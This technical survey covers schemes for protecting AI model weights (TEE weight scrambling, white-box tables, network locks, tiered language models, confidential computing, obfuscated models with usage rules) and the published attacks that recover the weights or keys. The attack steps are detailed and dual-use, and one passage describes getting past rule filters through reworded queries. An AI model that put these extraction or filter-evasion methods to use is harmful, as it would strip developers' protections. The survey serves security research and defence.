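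The scheme achieves virtual black-box (VBB) security if nobody can see inside the chip, which serves as an oracle. Apart from its encryption functions, the chip needs less than 1.3 KB of working memory, which should make it easier to secure than a full processor. But the chip has to do every multiplication by a secret weight. For each token, a model that used a trillion weights would need a trillion such multiplications, plus the encryption and decryption around them.

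### Are weights easier to hide than keys?

The number of weights in a network probably wouldn't be enough to protect them. The original 2004 attack took about 2^26 steps per byte of key. At that rate, recovering a trillion one-byte weights would take about 7 × 10^19 steps, or about a minute at 10^18 steps a second. The attack wouldn't transfer directly to a network, so this calculation is only suggestive.

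A thief also needs less precision to steal a model than to steal a key. One wrong bit makes a key useless until someone corrects it, but a model with small errors in all its weights may work almost as well as the original, and further training can repair some of the damage. The first part of the 2004 attack relies only on addition, which neural networks use throughout. In the toy cipher, that part left the starting point and step size of the renaming unknown, and the attacker needed the public S-box to find them. A network has no public S-box, but a thief could often do without finding such unknowns, because the next layer can compensate for a value that is shifted or rescaled.

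The extra time and storage this protection requires are a bigger problem for a neural network. Chow and colleagues expected developers to use their slow tables for small tasks, such as decrypting the key that unlocks a film, and ordinary code for the film itself, but a network uses its weights throughout its calculation. A table that multiplies an 8-bit value by one 8-bit weight has 256 two-byte entries, so it takes up 512 bytes instead of one. Tables for a trillion weights would take up 512 TB, not counting the tables that add up the results.

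The biggest difference between secret keys and model weights is what happens after a successful attack. A television service can send out new keys, and the old ones soon become worthless. The developer of a stolen model can train a new one at great expense, but the stolen copy still works. Giving each customer a differently scrambled file doesn't help much, because all the files contain the same model and a thief needs to unscramble only one.

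## Do practical methods of scrambling weights hold up?

White-box tables would be far too large for a modern network, so designers who want to protect models on customers' devices have looked for less demanding ways to disguise the weights. Many of these rely on a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated area of a processor whose contents the device's owner should not be able to read. Researchers have broken many of these schemes, usually because an operation that is quick to undo also leaves much of the weights' structure visible.

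### Dividing the work

Newer server hardware can run a whole model inside a TEE, but most phones and laptops cannot. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) puts the memory of TrustZone, a common TEE on phones, at 16 to 64 MB. A single table of weights in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters needs 224 MB in the format these schemes use.

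The device's graphics processor (GPU) is much faster than the TEE, but the owner can read everything on it. Designers therefore split the work. The GPU stores scrambled weights and does the large matrix multiplications, which account for most of the computation. The TEE keeps the secrets needed to correct the results and performs lighter steps such as activation functions.

Let X be the table of inputs to a layer and W its table of weights. The GPU multiplies X by a scrambled table W̃, and the TEE turns the result, XW̃, into XW.

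The obvious way to scramble W is to add a table R of random numbers. If the arithmetic is modulo a large prime and the entries of R are uniformly random, then W + R is also uniformly random and reveals nothing about W. But the TEE then has to subtract XR from the GPU's result, and computing XR takes as much work as computing XW. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* that the TEE might as well do the original multiplication itself.

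Practical schemes use changes that are easier to undo. Zhou and colleagues show that the weight scrambling in seven published schemes comes down to four operations:

| Operation | Scrambled weights W̃ | How the TEE recovers XW |
|---|---|---|
| Column permutation | WΠ | XW̃Π⁻¹ |
| Column scaling | WD | XW̃D⁻¹ |
| Sparse mask | W + S | XW̃ − XS |
| Low-rank mask | W + ABᵀ | XW̃ − (XA)Bᵀ |

Π puts the columns in a secret order, and D multiplies each column by its own secret number. Almost all entries of S are zero. A and B are tall, narrow matrices with r columns each. If W has 4,096 rows and columns and r is 2, computing (XA)Bᵀ takes about a thousandth as much work as computing XW.

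### What permutation and scaling leave visible

Suppose W has columns (1, 2) and (3, 1). The TEE multiplies the first column by 3 and the second by 2, then swaps them, so the GPU receives columns (6, 2) and (3, 6). For the input (1, 1), the GPU returns (8, 9). The TEE swaps these numbers back to (9, 8), then divides them by 3 and 2 to get the correct answer, (3, 4).

Drawn as arrows on a graph, the original columns point 63° and 18° above the horizontal, and the scrambled columns point 18° and 63°. Scaling changed the arrows' lengths and permutation changed their order, but neither changed their directions.

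This is a serious leak when the owner built the model by fine-tuning a public one, because fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly. Suppose the public model's columns are (1.1, 2) and (3, 0.9), which point at 61° and 17°. An attacker can match each scrambled column to the public column with the closest direction, then shrink it to that column's length. This gives (1.02, 2.04) and (2.97, 0.99), within about 2% of the secret weights. Matching is more reliable in real models because their columns have hundreds or thousands of entries, and unrelated columns of that size are almost always nearly perpendicular.

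The ArrowMatch attack, published in 2025, works this way. Its designers also proposed a defence, ArrowCloak, which combines permutation and scaling with a low-rank mask. The mask changes the columns' directions by adding a different multiple of one secret list of numbers to each column.

### Why combining the operations doesn't help

Repeating a cipher's rounds makes it stronger, so a designer might hope to gain security by applying the four operations many times. But two permutations in a row are equivalent to one permutation, two scalings are equivalent to one scaling, and two low-rank masks add up to another low-rank mask. Zhou and colleagues prove that any affordable sequence of these operations reduces to

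W̃ = (W + S + L)DΠ,

where L is a low-rank mask. (A cipher such as AES avoids this problem because the S-box in each round isn't linear.)

Their attack, Collapse, targets this general formula. It exploits the fact that a low-rank mask changes each column in only a few directions. For example, adding any multiple of (1, 1, 1) to the column (4, 1, 2) leaves the differences between its entries unchanged. The attacker doesn't know which directions the mask uses, but can find out by comparing several scrambled versions of the same weights. Some schemes supply these versions themselves, because the TEE regularly changes its secrets as a precaution. The attack has three stages:

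1. Line up the columns of different versions. The attacker takes 32 columns from each of two versions and counts how many independent directions they span together. If r is 2, the count is 36 when both groups come from the same 32 original columns, and each column that doesn't match adds one.
2. Compare four aligned versions to separate the low-rank masks, which change, from the weights, which don't.
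3. Match the columns to the public model and restore their approximate lengths. Entries that still look out of place probably belong to the sparse mask, so the attacker replaces them with the public model's entries. Fine-tuning on at most 1% as much data as the original training set repairs the remaining errors.

Zhou and colleagues tested Collapse on ten combinations of model and classification task, using models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. The defences included LoRO, which uses a low-rank mask, and TSQP, which uses scaling.

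| Attacker's starting point | Average accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Public model only | 62.5% |
| Weights protected by LoRO | 90.6% |
| Weights protected by TSQP | 90.5% |
| Weights protected by ArrowCloak | 90.3% |
| Weights protected by all four operations | 90.0% |
| Original, unprotected weights | 91.1% |

Attackers who fine-tuned the scrambled weights without first removing the masks reached only about 40%, well below what they could get from the public model. A designer who tried only that simple attack would have concluded that the schemes were secure. The results also suggest that changing the secrets more often can make a model easier to steal, because it gives the attacker more versions to compare.

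The tests covered each scheme's weight scrambling, not the complete systems. They also assumed a public base model. If the owner trained a model from scratch and never released a related one, the attacker would have nothing to match the columns against.

Zhou and colleagues propose a stronger defence that mixes both columns and rows in pairs, so that each visible column or row combines two secret ones. In the nine of ten tests they report for this defence, Collapse averaged only 62.2%, about what the public model alone would give. However, they didn't adapt the attack to the new defence, and they explicitly make no formal security claim for it. Mixing in pairs still leaves a lot of structure that an adapted attack might use.

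The new defence has about the same overhead as ArrowCloak, which is already slow. In a prototype, running one block of BERT-Base, a small language model, took 923 milliseconds with ArrowCloak. The GPU used only 6 milliseconds of that, and moving data and computing inside the TEE took the rest, though some of that delay may come from the prototype's Python code.

### Reused noise

Saini and colleagues found a weakness that doesn't depend on a public base model. They studied systems like TransLinkGuard, in which the weights are in a secret order and the TEE puts the data passing through the network into the same order. To stop the GPU's owner from seeing how the order changes, the TEE adds random noise, m, to the data before sending it out. It later subtracts the noise's effect, mW.

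With fresh noise each time, the TEE has to multiply m by W itself, which takes more than 70 milliseconds per layer in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. A designer can instead prepare, say, ten noise lists and their effects in advance, then combine them in new random proportions for each query, which takes 0.23 milliseconds. When Saini and colleagues ran the whole model, the first token took 187 seconds with fresh noise and 3.6 seconds with prepared noise.

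The prepared noise looks different every time, but it always lies within the same ten directions. In a simplified case, the noise comes from one prepared list of three numbers. The attacker, who controls what the GPU sends to the TEE, sends (0, 0, 0) and gets back pure noise, such as (2, 4, 8), so all the noise must be a multiple of (1, 2, 4). The attacker then sends (1, 0, 0) and gets (3, 7, 12). Subtracting 1 from the second number leaves (3, 6, 12), which is a multiple of (1, 2, 4). Subtracting it from either of the other numbers does not leave a multiple, so the secret order must move the first entry to second place.

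In simulations of the protocol, this method recovered the secret order for one layer of the 8-billion-parameter model in about 6 minutes and for one layer of a 405-billion-parameter model in about 101 minutes. Adding noise lists lengthened the attack only in proportion to their number. The reconstructed 8-billion-parameter model matched the original's score on a mathematics test and ran at 240 tokens per second, compared with 18 for the protected version.

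The same flaw affects a safety check in Soter and TSQP. Their TEEs add test inputs with known answers to the real data to catch a GPU that returns false results. Because the test inputs are combinations of a few prepared lists, an attacker can recognise them, answer them correctly and tamper with everything else.

### Masks that cancel between layers

*Amulet* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses dense random masks without making the TEE subtract their effects. It multiplies each layer's weights on both sides by random invertible matrices, so that one layer's mask cancels with the next layer's, much as Kilian's matrices do in the first general-purpose obfuscators. The TEE prepares the scrambled model in advance and then handles only the input and final output of each query. On models up to the size of GPT-2, protected inference took 2.8 to 4.8 times as long as unprotected inference.

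Amulet also masks the values that pass between layers. Mao and colleagues explain that someone who sees both the inputs and outputs of a linear layer can set up equations and solve for its weights, so scrambling the weights is not enough, no matter how well it is done.

Unlike most schemes of this type, Amulet comes with a mathematical argument that the scrambled model reveals nothing about the original weights. Any such argument has to cover everything the GPU receives, including the extra matrices it needs to evaluate activation functions. These matrices contain the same masks in disguised form. Kilian's method had a similar limit, because users needed a second matrix at each step.

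### Hiding a network in compiled code

Many developers have no TEE to rely on. Some put a model in an app as a standard model file, and others compile it into an executable program. Compiling alone offers little protection. BTD, a decompiler that identifies the network operation each piece of machine code performs, rebuilt every function in the unprotected baseline programs in *Protecting Floating-Point Computation for Deep Neural Network Binaries with Mixed Boolean-Arithmetic Obfuscation* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). Other decompilers include DND, which traces the code with symbols in place of numbers, and NeuroScope, which monitors the program while it runs.

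ModelObfuscator disguises the network's structure in model files on phones by renaming and merging operations. This leaves the data exposed while the model runs, so a later system, DynaMO, also disguises the linear operations at runtime and corrects the results at the end. It can't disguise nonlinear operations this way.

Hu and colleagues developed FLOB, which replaces simple arithmetic in compiled networks with long expressions that mix arithmetic and logic. For example, x − y equals (x XOR y) − 2 × ((NOT x) AND y). If x = 6 and y = 3, this gives 5 − 2 × 1 = 3. Such rules work for whole numbers but not for floating-point numbers, so FLOB first converts each 64-bit value into a whole number of 2,240 bits. With FLOB applied, BTD could rebuild only 4.51% of the functions, compared with about 37% under an earlier defence called NeuroShield.

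That figure measures resistance to a decompiler that wasn't designed with FLOB in mind. When Hu and colleagues gave individual expressions to three tools built to simplify this kind of code, the tools solved 36% to 65% of them at FLOB's mildest setting, and fewer at stronger ones. FLOB also disguises operations more than the numbers they work on. In the published example, a disguised addition takes ordinary floating-point values and returns an ordinary value. Attackers have extracted keys from white-box ciphers by recording such values, without understanding the surrounding code.

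### Publishing coefficients instead of weights

*Taylor Unswift* (Wang, Chuang and colleagues, 2024) proposes TaylorMLP, a method for language models that also works without special hardware. Part of each transformer layer multiplies a weight w by f(z + b), where f is a smooth activation function, z depends on the input and b is a bias. A Taylor series approximates this product near a chosen point z₀ as a sum of powers of z − z₀, each multiplied by a fixed coefficient. The developer publishes z₀ and the coefficients and keeps w and b secret.

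The scheme deliberately slows the model down, because each extra power adds computation. With powers up to the eighth, Llama-3-8B took about ten times as long to produce each token, with no loss of average accuracy. People could test the model on their private data, but to use it on a large scale they would have to ask the developer for the real weights. Wang and colleagues called recovering the weights from the coefficients "infeasible". In their experiments, attempts to rebuild the weights by fine-tuning produced models that averaged less than 10% on standard tests.

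Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes*, recovered the weights with division and some equation solving. For easy arithmetic, let f(z) = 1/z, w = 8 and z₀ + b = 2, and write d for z − z₀. The series is then

8/(2 + d) = 4 − 2d + d² − …

The coefficients of d and d² are both proportional to the secret weight w, so dividing the first by the second cancels it. For this function, the result is always −(z₀ + b), which here is −2, so z₀ + b is 2. The coefficient of d² is w/2³, which equals 1, so w is 8. Since z₀ is public, the attacker can also work out b.

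The method is the same for real activation functions, but a computer has to solve the equations numerically. In six models, Yang and colleagues recovered at least 99.76% of the protected weights to within 1%. The attack on the largest model, Llama-2-13B, took less than ten minutes on a desktop processor, and they estimate that renting a similar machine for it would cost 22 cents.

### What should a release scheme guarantee?

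Wang and colleagues had not defined exactly what an attacker should be unable to do. Yang and colleagues propose three definitions, each in the form of a game:

- **Weight recovery.** The attacker receives the released file and wins by producing weights close to the originals.
- **Efficient inference.** The attacker wins by getting the released model's answer to a random input with less computation than running the released model takes.
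- **Indistinguishability.** The attacker receives two sets of weights from separate training runs on the same data, along with a released version of one of them, and wins by identifying which it came from.

Security against weight recovery is the weakest of these guarantees, because a thief doesn't need the exact weights. TaylorMLP does not provide even that. The efficient-inference game is closer to TaylorMLP's purpose, and a thief could win it by finding a faster approximation. But the game limits computation only within a single run, while a real thief can spend ten minutes recovering the weights once and save time on every later query.

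The indistinguishability game is too demanding because two separately trained networks almost always disagree on some inputs, and running the released model on such an input reveals which of the two it is. If the game required both sets of weights to compute the same function, it would be very close to the one that defines indistinguishability obfuscation (iO).

### Why are there so few proofs?

Designers of most of these schemes try the attacks they know, find that these fail, and conclude that the scheme is secure. For example, *MirageNet* (Zheng, Li and Ding, 2026) splits an image network's filters into shared and individual parts, adds decoys, and reports that leading attacks then do no better than random guessing. Such tests can rule out a bad design, but they don't cover attacks that someone invents after seeing the scheme. TaylorMLP's designers tested it against fine-tuning, but an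 algebraic attack broke it.

Weight-scrambling schemes, like local mixing, have no security proof and no long record of failed attacks to make up for it. Their record is short because the schemes are new and differ from one another.

The alternative is a reduction, a procedure for turning any successful attack on the scheme into a solution to a problem that experts believe is hard. Yang and colleagues say this requires an exact description of the scheme, a precise definition of a successful attack, a stated hardness assumption, and a proof connecting them. Reductions are difficult for weights because hard problems in cryptography usually involve secrets chosen at random, while a fine-tuned model may be very close to a public one. The hardness therefore has to come from the mask, which the TEE must also be able to remove with little computation.

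Such a mask might be built from the learning with errors (LWE) problem. Suppose the TEE works modulo a large number and adds AB + E to the weights, where A is a random table with r columns, B is a secret random table with r rows, and E contains small random errors. If LWE is hard, this mask looks random even to someone who knows A, so it hides the weights no matter what the attacker already knows about them. The GPU can compute XA, and the TEE can multiply that by B and subtract XAB from the GPU's output. If the TEE scaled up the weights before masking them, it can remove the small remaining error, XE, by rounding.

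The errors turn an insecure low-rank mask into one with a security proof, but r would have to be around 1,000 instead of 2. For a table with 16,384 rows and columns, the TEE would still have to do about 6% of the original multiplication, and for a table with 1,000 rows and columns, the scheme would save the TEE no work. The scheme would also have to hide the values passing between layers, as Amulet does.

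## Can a network be locked so that it works only with a key?

A lock lets anyone have the model file, but the network performs badly, or lacks certain abilities, without a key. Weight-scrambling schemes instead try to stop a thief from reading the model. Compute-and-compare programs also have locks, which come with a security proof, while the network locks described below rely on experiments.

Ordinary encryption makes a file useless without its key, but users have to decrypt the weights to run the network, which leaves them with an unprotected copy. Some locks avoid this by keeping the key in hardware that corrects the calculations as the network runs. Others let people without the key run the network with fewer abilities, which encryption can't do. A lock that does neither protects the network less well than encrypting the file would, though it may have another use, such as proving ownership.

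### How the locks work

Chakraborty, Mondal and Srivastava (2020), in *Hardware-Assisted Intellectual Property Protection of Deep Learning Models*, put the key in a chip. Their method, HPNN, gives some neurons a secret bit each. If the bit is 1, the chip reverses the sign of the neuron's input before applying ReLU. The developer chooses the key first and then trains the network with these reversals in place.

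In the opening example, N1's first neuron computes ReLU(x − 1). A locked file could contain 1 − x instead, and the corresponding key bit would be 1. At x = 2, the chip restores the sign and the network outputs 8. Without the chip, the first neuron outputs 0 and the network outputs 2. In tests on image classifiers, accuracy was 73 to 80 percentage points lower for unauthorised users.

*Rethinking Deep Neural Network Ownership Verification* (Fan, Ng and Chan, 2019) locks the normalization layers, which rescale and shift the values passing through a network. A normal model file stores the scales and shifts. In a "passport" layer, the software calculates them by applying the previous layer's weights to a secret input, the passport, and averaging the results. If those weights are 1 and 2, the passport (2, 1) gives a scale of 1 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 4. The wrong passport (1, −2) gives −3, which is wrong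 in both sign and size.

A third kind of lock changes the images instead of the network. MaungMaung and Kiya (2021), in *A Protection Method of Trained CNN Model with Secret Key*, divide each image into small blocks and use a key to reorder the values in each block, or to invert or encrypt some of them. They train the network only on transformed images, so users have to transform theirs in the same way. Protection depends heavily on block size. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, a network trained on 4 × 4 blocks with some values inverted was right 93.4% of the time with the correct key and 12.7% with wrong ones. With 16 × 16 blocks, it was still right 88.3% of the time with wrong keys.

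*NNSplitter* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2023) damages a few critical weights and keeps the information needed to repair them in a TEE. Changing 275 of the more than 11 million weights in ResNet-18, an image classifier, cut its accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 93.07% to 10%, which is no better than guessing. Changing the same number of randomly chosen weights left accuracy at about 91%. The changes form a sparse mask, which some TEE schemes also use. To save secure memory, NNSplitter changes only weights that were almost equal to begin with, so the TEE needs to store only their positions and one shared value.

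A newer lock, by Rajendran and colleagues, uses a key that the device generates from tiny manufacturing differences in its hardware. Each of the key's 256 bits determines whether the owner swaps two neighbouring columns of weights, according to *Attack on a PUF-based Secure Binary Neural Network* (Basak, Patil and colleagues, 2025). The device swaps any swapped columns back when it runs the network.

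### What is a locked file worth to a thief?

The table gives one attack result for each kind of lock, except input transformations, which have two. The first and last rows are for handwritten digits, and the others are for CIFAR-10.

| Lock | Attack | What the attacker used | Accuracy without the key | Accuracy regained | Original accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign reversal, 128-bit key | Querying a licensed device | 1,464 queries | 16.4% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
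| Passports | Forging substitute scales | 1,000 labelled images | Not given | 84.2% | 90.2% |
| Inverted inputs | Fine-tuning with a wrong key | 10,000 labelled images | 12.7% | 87.1% | 93.4% |
| Partly encrypted inputs | Searching for the key | Labelled images, number not given | 18.4% | 81.0% | 92.3% |
| NNSplitter, 876 weights changed | Fine-tuning | 5,000 labelled images | 10.8% | 48.8% | 92.4% |
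| Column swaps | Searching for the key | 5,000 labelled images | 58.0% | 93.5% | 96.5% |

These figures alone don't show whether a lock worked. A thief with 5,000 labelled images could train a new network on them without using the stolen one. The lock worked only if the locked file gives the thief no better result than the new network would, which would make the file worthless to them.

The fine-tuning results for NNSplitter and for the inverted inputs lack this comparison, so it is unclear how much the locked weights contributed to the 87.1% accuracy reached with 10,000 images. Fine-tuning on 1,000 images gave only 47.4%, which suggests that much of the recovered accuracy came from the new data.

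HPNN did pass a test of this kind. According to *Evaluating the Security of Logic Locking on Deep Neural Networks*, by Li, Zhao and colleagues, HPNN's designers showed that fine-tuning from a random wrong key takes more computation than training a network from scratch.

NNSplitter's result also depends on the attacker's method. From the design, an attacker can tell that the damaged weights all had nearly the same value before they were changed, about −0.0012 in the ResNet-18 example, so the main unknown is which weights to repair. The NNSplitter paper tested fine-tuning and clipping the largest weights, and accuracy stayed below 50% under both. It did not test a search that uses this knowledge.

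### Forging a substitute key

An attacker doesn't need the original passport, because any scales and shifts that make the network work will do. *Effective Ambiguity Attack Against Passport-based DNN Intellectual Property Protection Schemes* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2023) replaces each passport layer with an ordinary normalization layer and trains that layer's scales and shifts on a small set of images, leaving the rest of the network unchanged.

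Training the scales directly works poorly because they rarely change sign, and many may have started with the wrong sign. Chen and colleagues therefore pass all the scales in a layer through a small trainable network, which makes it easier for them to change sign. With 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, or 2% of the training set, this raised the recovered accuracy from 64.8% to 84.2%. A network trained from scratch would almost certainly learn far less from so few images, so most of that accuracy must have come from the stolen weights.

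The attack also worked with images that the owner had never used. In one test, the owner trained a network on 40,000 images and the attacker had 10,000 others. The forged scales gave 92.2% accuracy, compared with 93.1% for the real passport. The gap was wider on harder tasks. On a set of photographs in 256 categories, with ten passport layers, the attack reached 47.9% accuracy, compared with the original 55.4%.

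### Searching for the key

An attacker can guess the column-swap lock's key one bit at a time, because each correct bit tends to make the network slightly more accurate. A good cipher prevents this by making a nearly right key as useless as a completely wrong one. Basak and colleagues start with a key of all zeros, try both values of each bit and keep whichever gives the higher accuracy. This takes a few hundred trials instead of 2^256. In about seven minutes they recovered 85% of the bits, enough to bring the network within three percentage points of its original accuracy.

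They also trained a new network on the same 5,000 images, and it reached only 59% accuracy. That baseline seems too low, since simple classifiers trained on a few thousand of these digits usually get more than 90% right. The attack clearly breaks the lock, but a thief might have done almost as well without the stolen network.

MaungMaung and Kiya tried a similar search on their own locks, swapping pairs of entries in a guessed key and keeping the swaps that helped. It worked well only on partly encrypted images. The encrypted values in those images are nearly useless to the network, so the attacker just has to find which values the owner left unencrypted. The search reached 37.4% accuracy on inverted images and 25.7% on reordered ones.

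Those lower figures are weak evidence of security. Swapping entries can't change how many values the key inverts, so a search that starts with the wrong number can never find the exact key. An attacker could also put a trainable layer in front of the network. A 4 × 4 block in three colours has 48 values, and reordering or inverting them is a linear map plus a constant, the same for every block, so the layer would have only 2,352 adjustable numbers. MaungMaung and Kiya did not test this attack.

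Li and colleagues attack HPNN without any training data. Their attacker is a customer who has the published weights and a licensed device but can't read the key inside it. Suppose each of the two neurons in N1 might have its sign reversed. The four possible keys give outputs of 8, 2, 6 and 0 at x = 2, so a single query to the device reveals both bits.

A real key has too many combinations to compare this way, so the attack works through the neurons layer by layer. As in the extraction attacks on ReLU networks, the attacker makes small changes to the input to find which side of its bend a neuron is on, which reveals the key bit. If no change isolates the neuron from others in its layer, the attacker treats the unknown bits as adjustable numbers and trains them to match the device's outputs. The attacker then checks the result by looking for the next layer's bends in the expected places.

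This recovered every key bit in all 12 tests. Recovering the largest keys, of 196 bits, took about 21 minutes for an 18-layer image network and just under two hours for a vision transformer, with around 100,000 queries each. The locks on these two networks hardly worked in the first place. Random wrong keys lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point, probably because 196 neurons are a small share of the total.

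### Hiding abilities in a language model

A developer may want to publish a language model's general abilities and lock only the sensitive ones. One method trains the model to act less capable unless the prompt contains a password. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which a few demonstrations were enough to restore the hidden abilities without the password.

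Their alternative, Tiered Language Models (TLMs), puts the lock in the arrangement of the weights. The key is a list of swaps, each exchanging an attention head or a neuron in one layer with one in another layer. Moving neurons between layers changes the calculation, whereas swapping two within a layer would not, as N1 and N2 show. The swaps affect about 5% of the parameters.

An ordinary model would stop working if someone rearranged it like this, so the developer has to train both arrangements from the start:

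1. During pretraining, both arrangements learn from the same public text. The movable weights learn only from the keyed arrangement, which forces the public arrangement to rely on the other 95%.
2. The developer then freezes those other weights and trains the movable ones on private data, using the keyed arrangement. A penalty discourages any change in the public model's behaviour.

El Feghali and colleagues pretrained models with 180 million and 650 million parameters. With the key, the larger model learned Spanish and how to follow instructions, while the public arrangement improved at neither. The smaller model recalled 400 invented biographies perfectly with the key and not at all without it. Training the keyed arrangement at every twentieth step added about 5% to the computation, and the public model needed roughly 6% more steps to match an ordinary one.

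To test the lock, they gave an attacker half the biographies and fine-tuned the public arrangement on them. After 100 passes through this data, the model recalled nothing from the other half. Models that had never contained the biographies did equally well, so the hidden facts gave the attacker no advantage. Many tests of image locks lack this comparison. However, this test covered only isolated facts, and one invented person's salary gives no clue to another's. The attack tests did not cover Spanish or instruction-following, where a few examples might do more to revive a hidden ability.

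A second test applied random parts of the key. Recall stayed near zero until the attacker had more than 90% of the swaps, then rose steeply. Recall would therefore give an attacker's search almost no guidance. But the keyed arrangement is also good at ordinary English, and an attacker might be able to follow small improvements there instead. El Feghali and colleagues list structured searches for the key among the attacks they haven't tried, and they offer no security proof. They also found that private training changes the sizes of the weights in ways that partly reveal which weights the key moves, though not where it moves them.

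Nobody yet knows whether the separation would hold in a much larger model. A trillion-parameter model has more than 1,500 times as many parameters as the larger TLM. The tests also used harmless stand-ins for the dangerous abilities that developers would want to lock, because models this small don't have those abilities.

### What if one user shares the key?

The key for a TLM with 200 billion parameters would take about 550 KB. El Feghali and colleagues count this small size as an advantage, since a set of add-on weights for the same purpose would take about 4 GB, but it also makes the key easy to leak. The developer can't cancel a leaked key, because the private abilities are already in every published copy. TLMs can have several levels of access, and users at each level also hold the keys to the levels below, so a leak from the top level would unlock everything.

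A user could also apply the swaps, save the result as an ordinary model file and publish it. Someone with a passport could do the same by saving the scales and shifts it produces. Giving each customer a different key might help the developer trace a leaked key. With HPNN this needs no retraining, because the developer can change a key bit by reversing the signs of the corresponding neuron's weights and bias. But every HPNN file unlocks to the same weights, so a published unlocked copy wouldn't show which customer it came from.

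Tying the key to one machine makes casual sharing harder. In *A PUF-Based Approach for Copy Protection of Intellectual Property*, Dorfmeister, Ferrarotti and colleagues (2026) bind some of a network's weights to the physical fingerprint of a production machine. If a competitor builds a copy of the machine and installs the original's software on it, the network fails. But the customer still has a working device, which is all Li and colleagues needed to extract HPNN's key.

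Passports offer some help after a leak, because the signs of the scales encode the owner's signature. A customer who publishes the original scales also publishes the signature. In the test with separate training images, however, about 92% of the signs in the forged scales differed from the owner's, so a thief could remove the signature and claim the network as their own.

A lock can slow down someone who finds the file but has no key, working device or useful data. That may be enough for a commercial product if most customers would rather pay than break a contract. If the locked ability is dangerous, the developer has to trust every key holder for as long as copies of the file exist.

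## How could a capable model be distributed without usable weights?

A developer who doesn't want to trust every key holder can keep the weights away from users altogether. Most do this by hosting the model, which also lets them fix its faults or withdraw it later. But users then have to send their data to someone else's computer, and they lose access if the service closes. The developer can instead put the model on machines it doesn't run, as an encrypted file, inside a processor that supports confidential computing, or as a fully obfuscated program.

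### Encrypted model files

*CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes a file format in which each table of weights has its own encryption key. A master key encrypts these keys, and a server the developer trusts can hold the master key. The file also contains the developer's conditions for use, with a digital signature that reveals any tampering. To open the model, software on the user's computer checks some of the conditions and sends the server details of the machine. If the server accepts them, it releases the master key.

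In one test, an encrypted model with 32 billion parameters took 108 seconds to load, compared with 21 seconds without encryption. Once loaded, it produced about ten tokens per second in both cases.

Encryption protects the weights from people who have the file but no key, the only attackers Zhu and colleagues consider. It doesn't stop a paying customer, because the software keeps the decrypted weights in ordinary memory, where anyone who controls the computer can copy them. A customer could also change the software to skip its local checks. The server could release the key only to protected hardware, but the weights would then be only as safe as that hardware.

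### Running the whole model in protected hardware

Newer servers can run a whole model inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). Intel's TDX encrypts the memory of a virtual machine, and Nvidia's confidential computing extends the protection to graphics processors and the links between them. Before sending the key that decrypts the weights, the developer requests an attestation from the machine, which is a report of the software it is running, with a signature that traces back to the chip maker. In principle, the server's operator cannot then read the weights or the users' prompts.

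Confidential computing can protect a model with little loss of speed. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran language models on Nvidia's B200 processors with and without protection. Well-configured systems lost about 1–3% of their throughput, while standard software lost 30–40%. The arithmetic hardly slowed down, but each command to the processor took 15.7 microseconds instead of 3.5 because it had to cross an encrypted link. In a test with about 181 commands per step, protection made the processor 2.4 times slower when it received the commands one at a time, but only 4% slower when it received them as a single package.

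Results for the older H100 processor vary more. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025) measured a 4–8% loss of throughput. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports that users waited about 21% longer for a model with 7 billion parameters and 27–30% longer for one with 30 billion.

Asad and Grunseid, who work at Confidential.ai, did not test whether the protection holds. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) showed that it fails against someone with physical access to the server. Using equipment that cost less than $1,000, they extracted the keys that Intel machines use to sign attestations. They could then make an unprotected machine pass as a protected one, even in checks of Nvidia's confidential computing. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) describes two other physical attacks, WireTap and Battering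 RAM, which also need only cheap equipment.

Intel and AMD consider such attacks out of scope because they expect data centre operators to guard their machines. That assumption fails when the customer who wants the weights owns the server. If the developer relied on attestation alone, one such customer could fake a protected machine, receive the key, copy the weights and publish them. Intel has indicated that it can't fix the underlying weakness in existing processors with an update.

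Chuang and colleagues report that some services now check that a processor is in a secure location. The developer then has to trust whoever runs that location. Confidential computing can therefore help a developer who rents servers from a reputable company, or users who want to hide their prompts from a host, but it isn't a safe way to give a model to a customer the developer doesn't trust. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* describes Nvidia's system as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect, so other weaknesses may be hard to find.

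### Obfuscating a model together with its rules

A fully obfuscated program would need no special hardware, and the developer could build usage rules into it. The program would run the model on the user's input, check whether the rules permit the answer, and return either the answer or a refusal. When a developer publishes a model's weights with a separate filter, users can delete the filter. To remove the rules from an obfuscated program, they would have to find where the model ends and the rules begin.

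Sora and Enrico sketched a version of this idea in a draft passage that they left out of the visible text of their proposal. As in Garg and colleagues' 2013 method, users would run an encrypted model, and a small obfuscated program would hold the key needed to decrypt the answer. The program would decrypt it only if the user proved that the request met the rules. Removing the check would not help the user, because that would also remove the key. In Sora and Enrico's example, the owners of medical records allow a model to use the records to design cancer drugs but not deadly viruses.

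Indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) would protect the refused answers if another program of the same size gave the same permitted answers and refusals without containing the refused information. No efficient algorithm could tell the obfuscated versions of the two programs apart, so none could extract that information from either. If the model were a table of facts, the developer could get such a program by deleting the refused entries. A language model may have no such equivalent, because the biology it needs for permitted answers may be enough to work out the refused ones.

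Writing the rule may be harder than hiding it, because a program can't determine why someone wants an answer. A user could describe work on a virus as vaccine research, or divide it into questions that each look harmless. The user could also try thousands of wordings offline without anyone noticing. A company that hosts a model can update its filter when it discovers a wording that gets through, but it can't update obfuscated copies that people already have.

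vitalik suggests that blockchains could keep the records that an obfuscated program can't keep for itself. For example, the program could demand proof that the user had registered each query on a blockchain, which would limit the total number of queries. No company would have to run the model, but users would have to go online for every new query.

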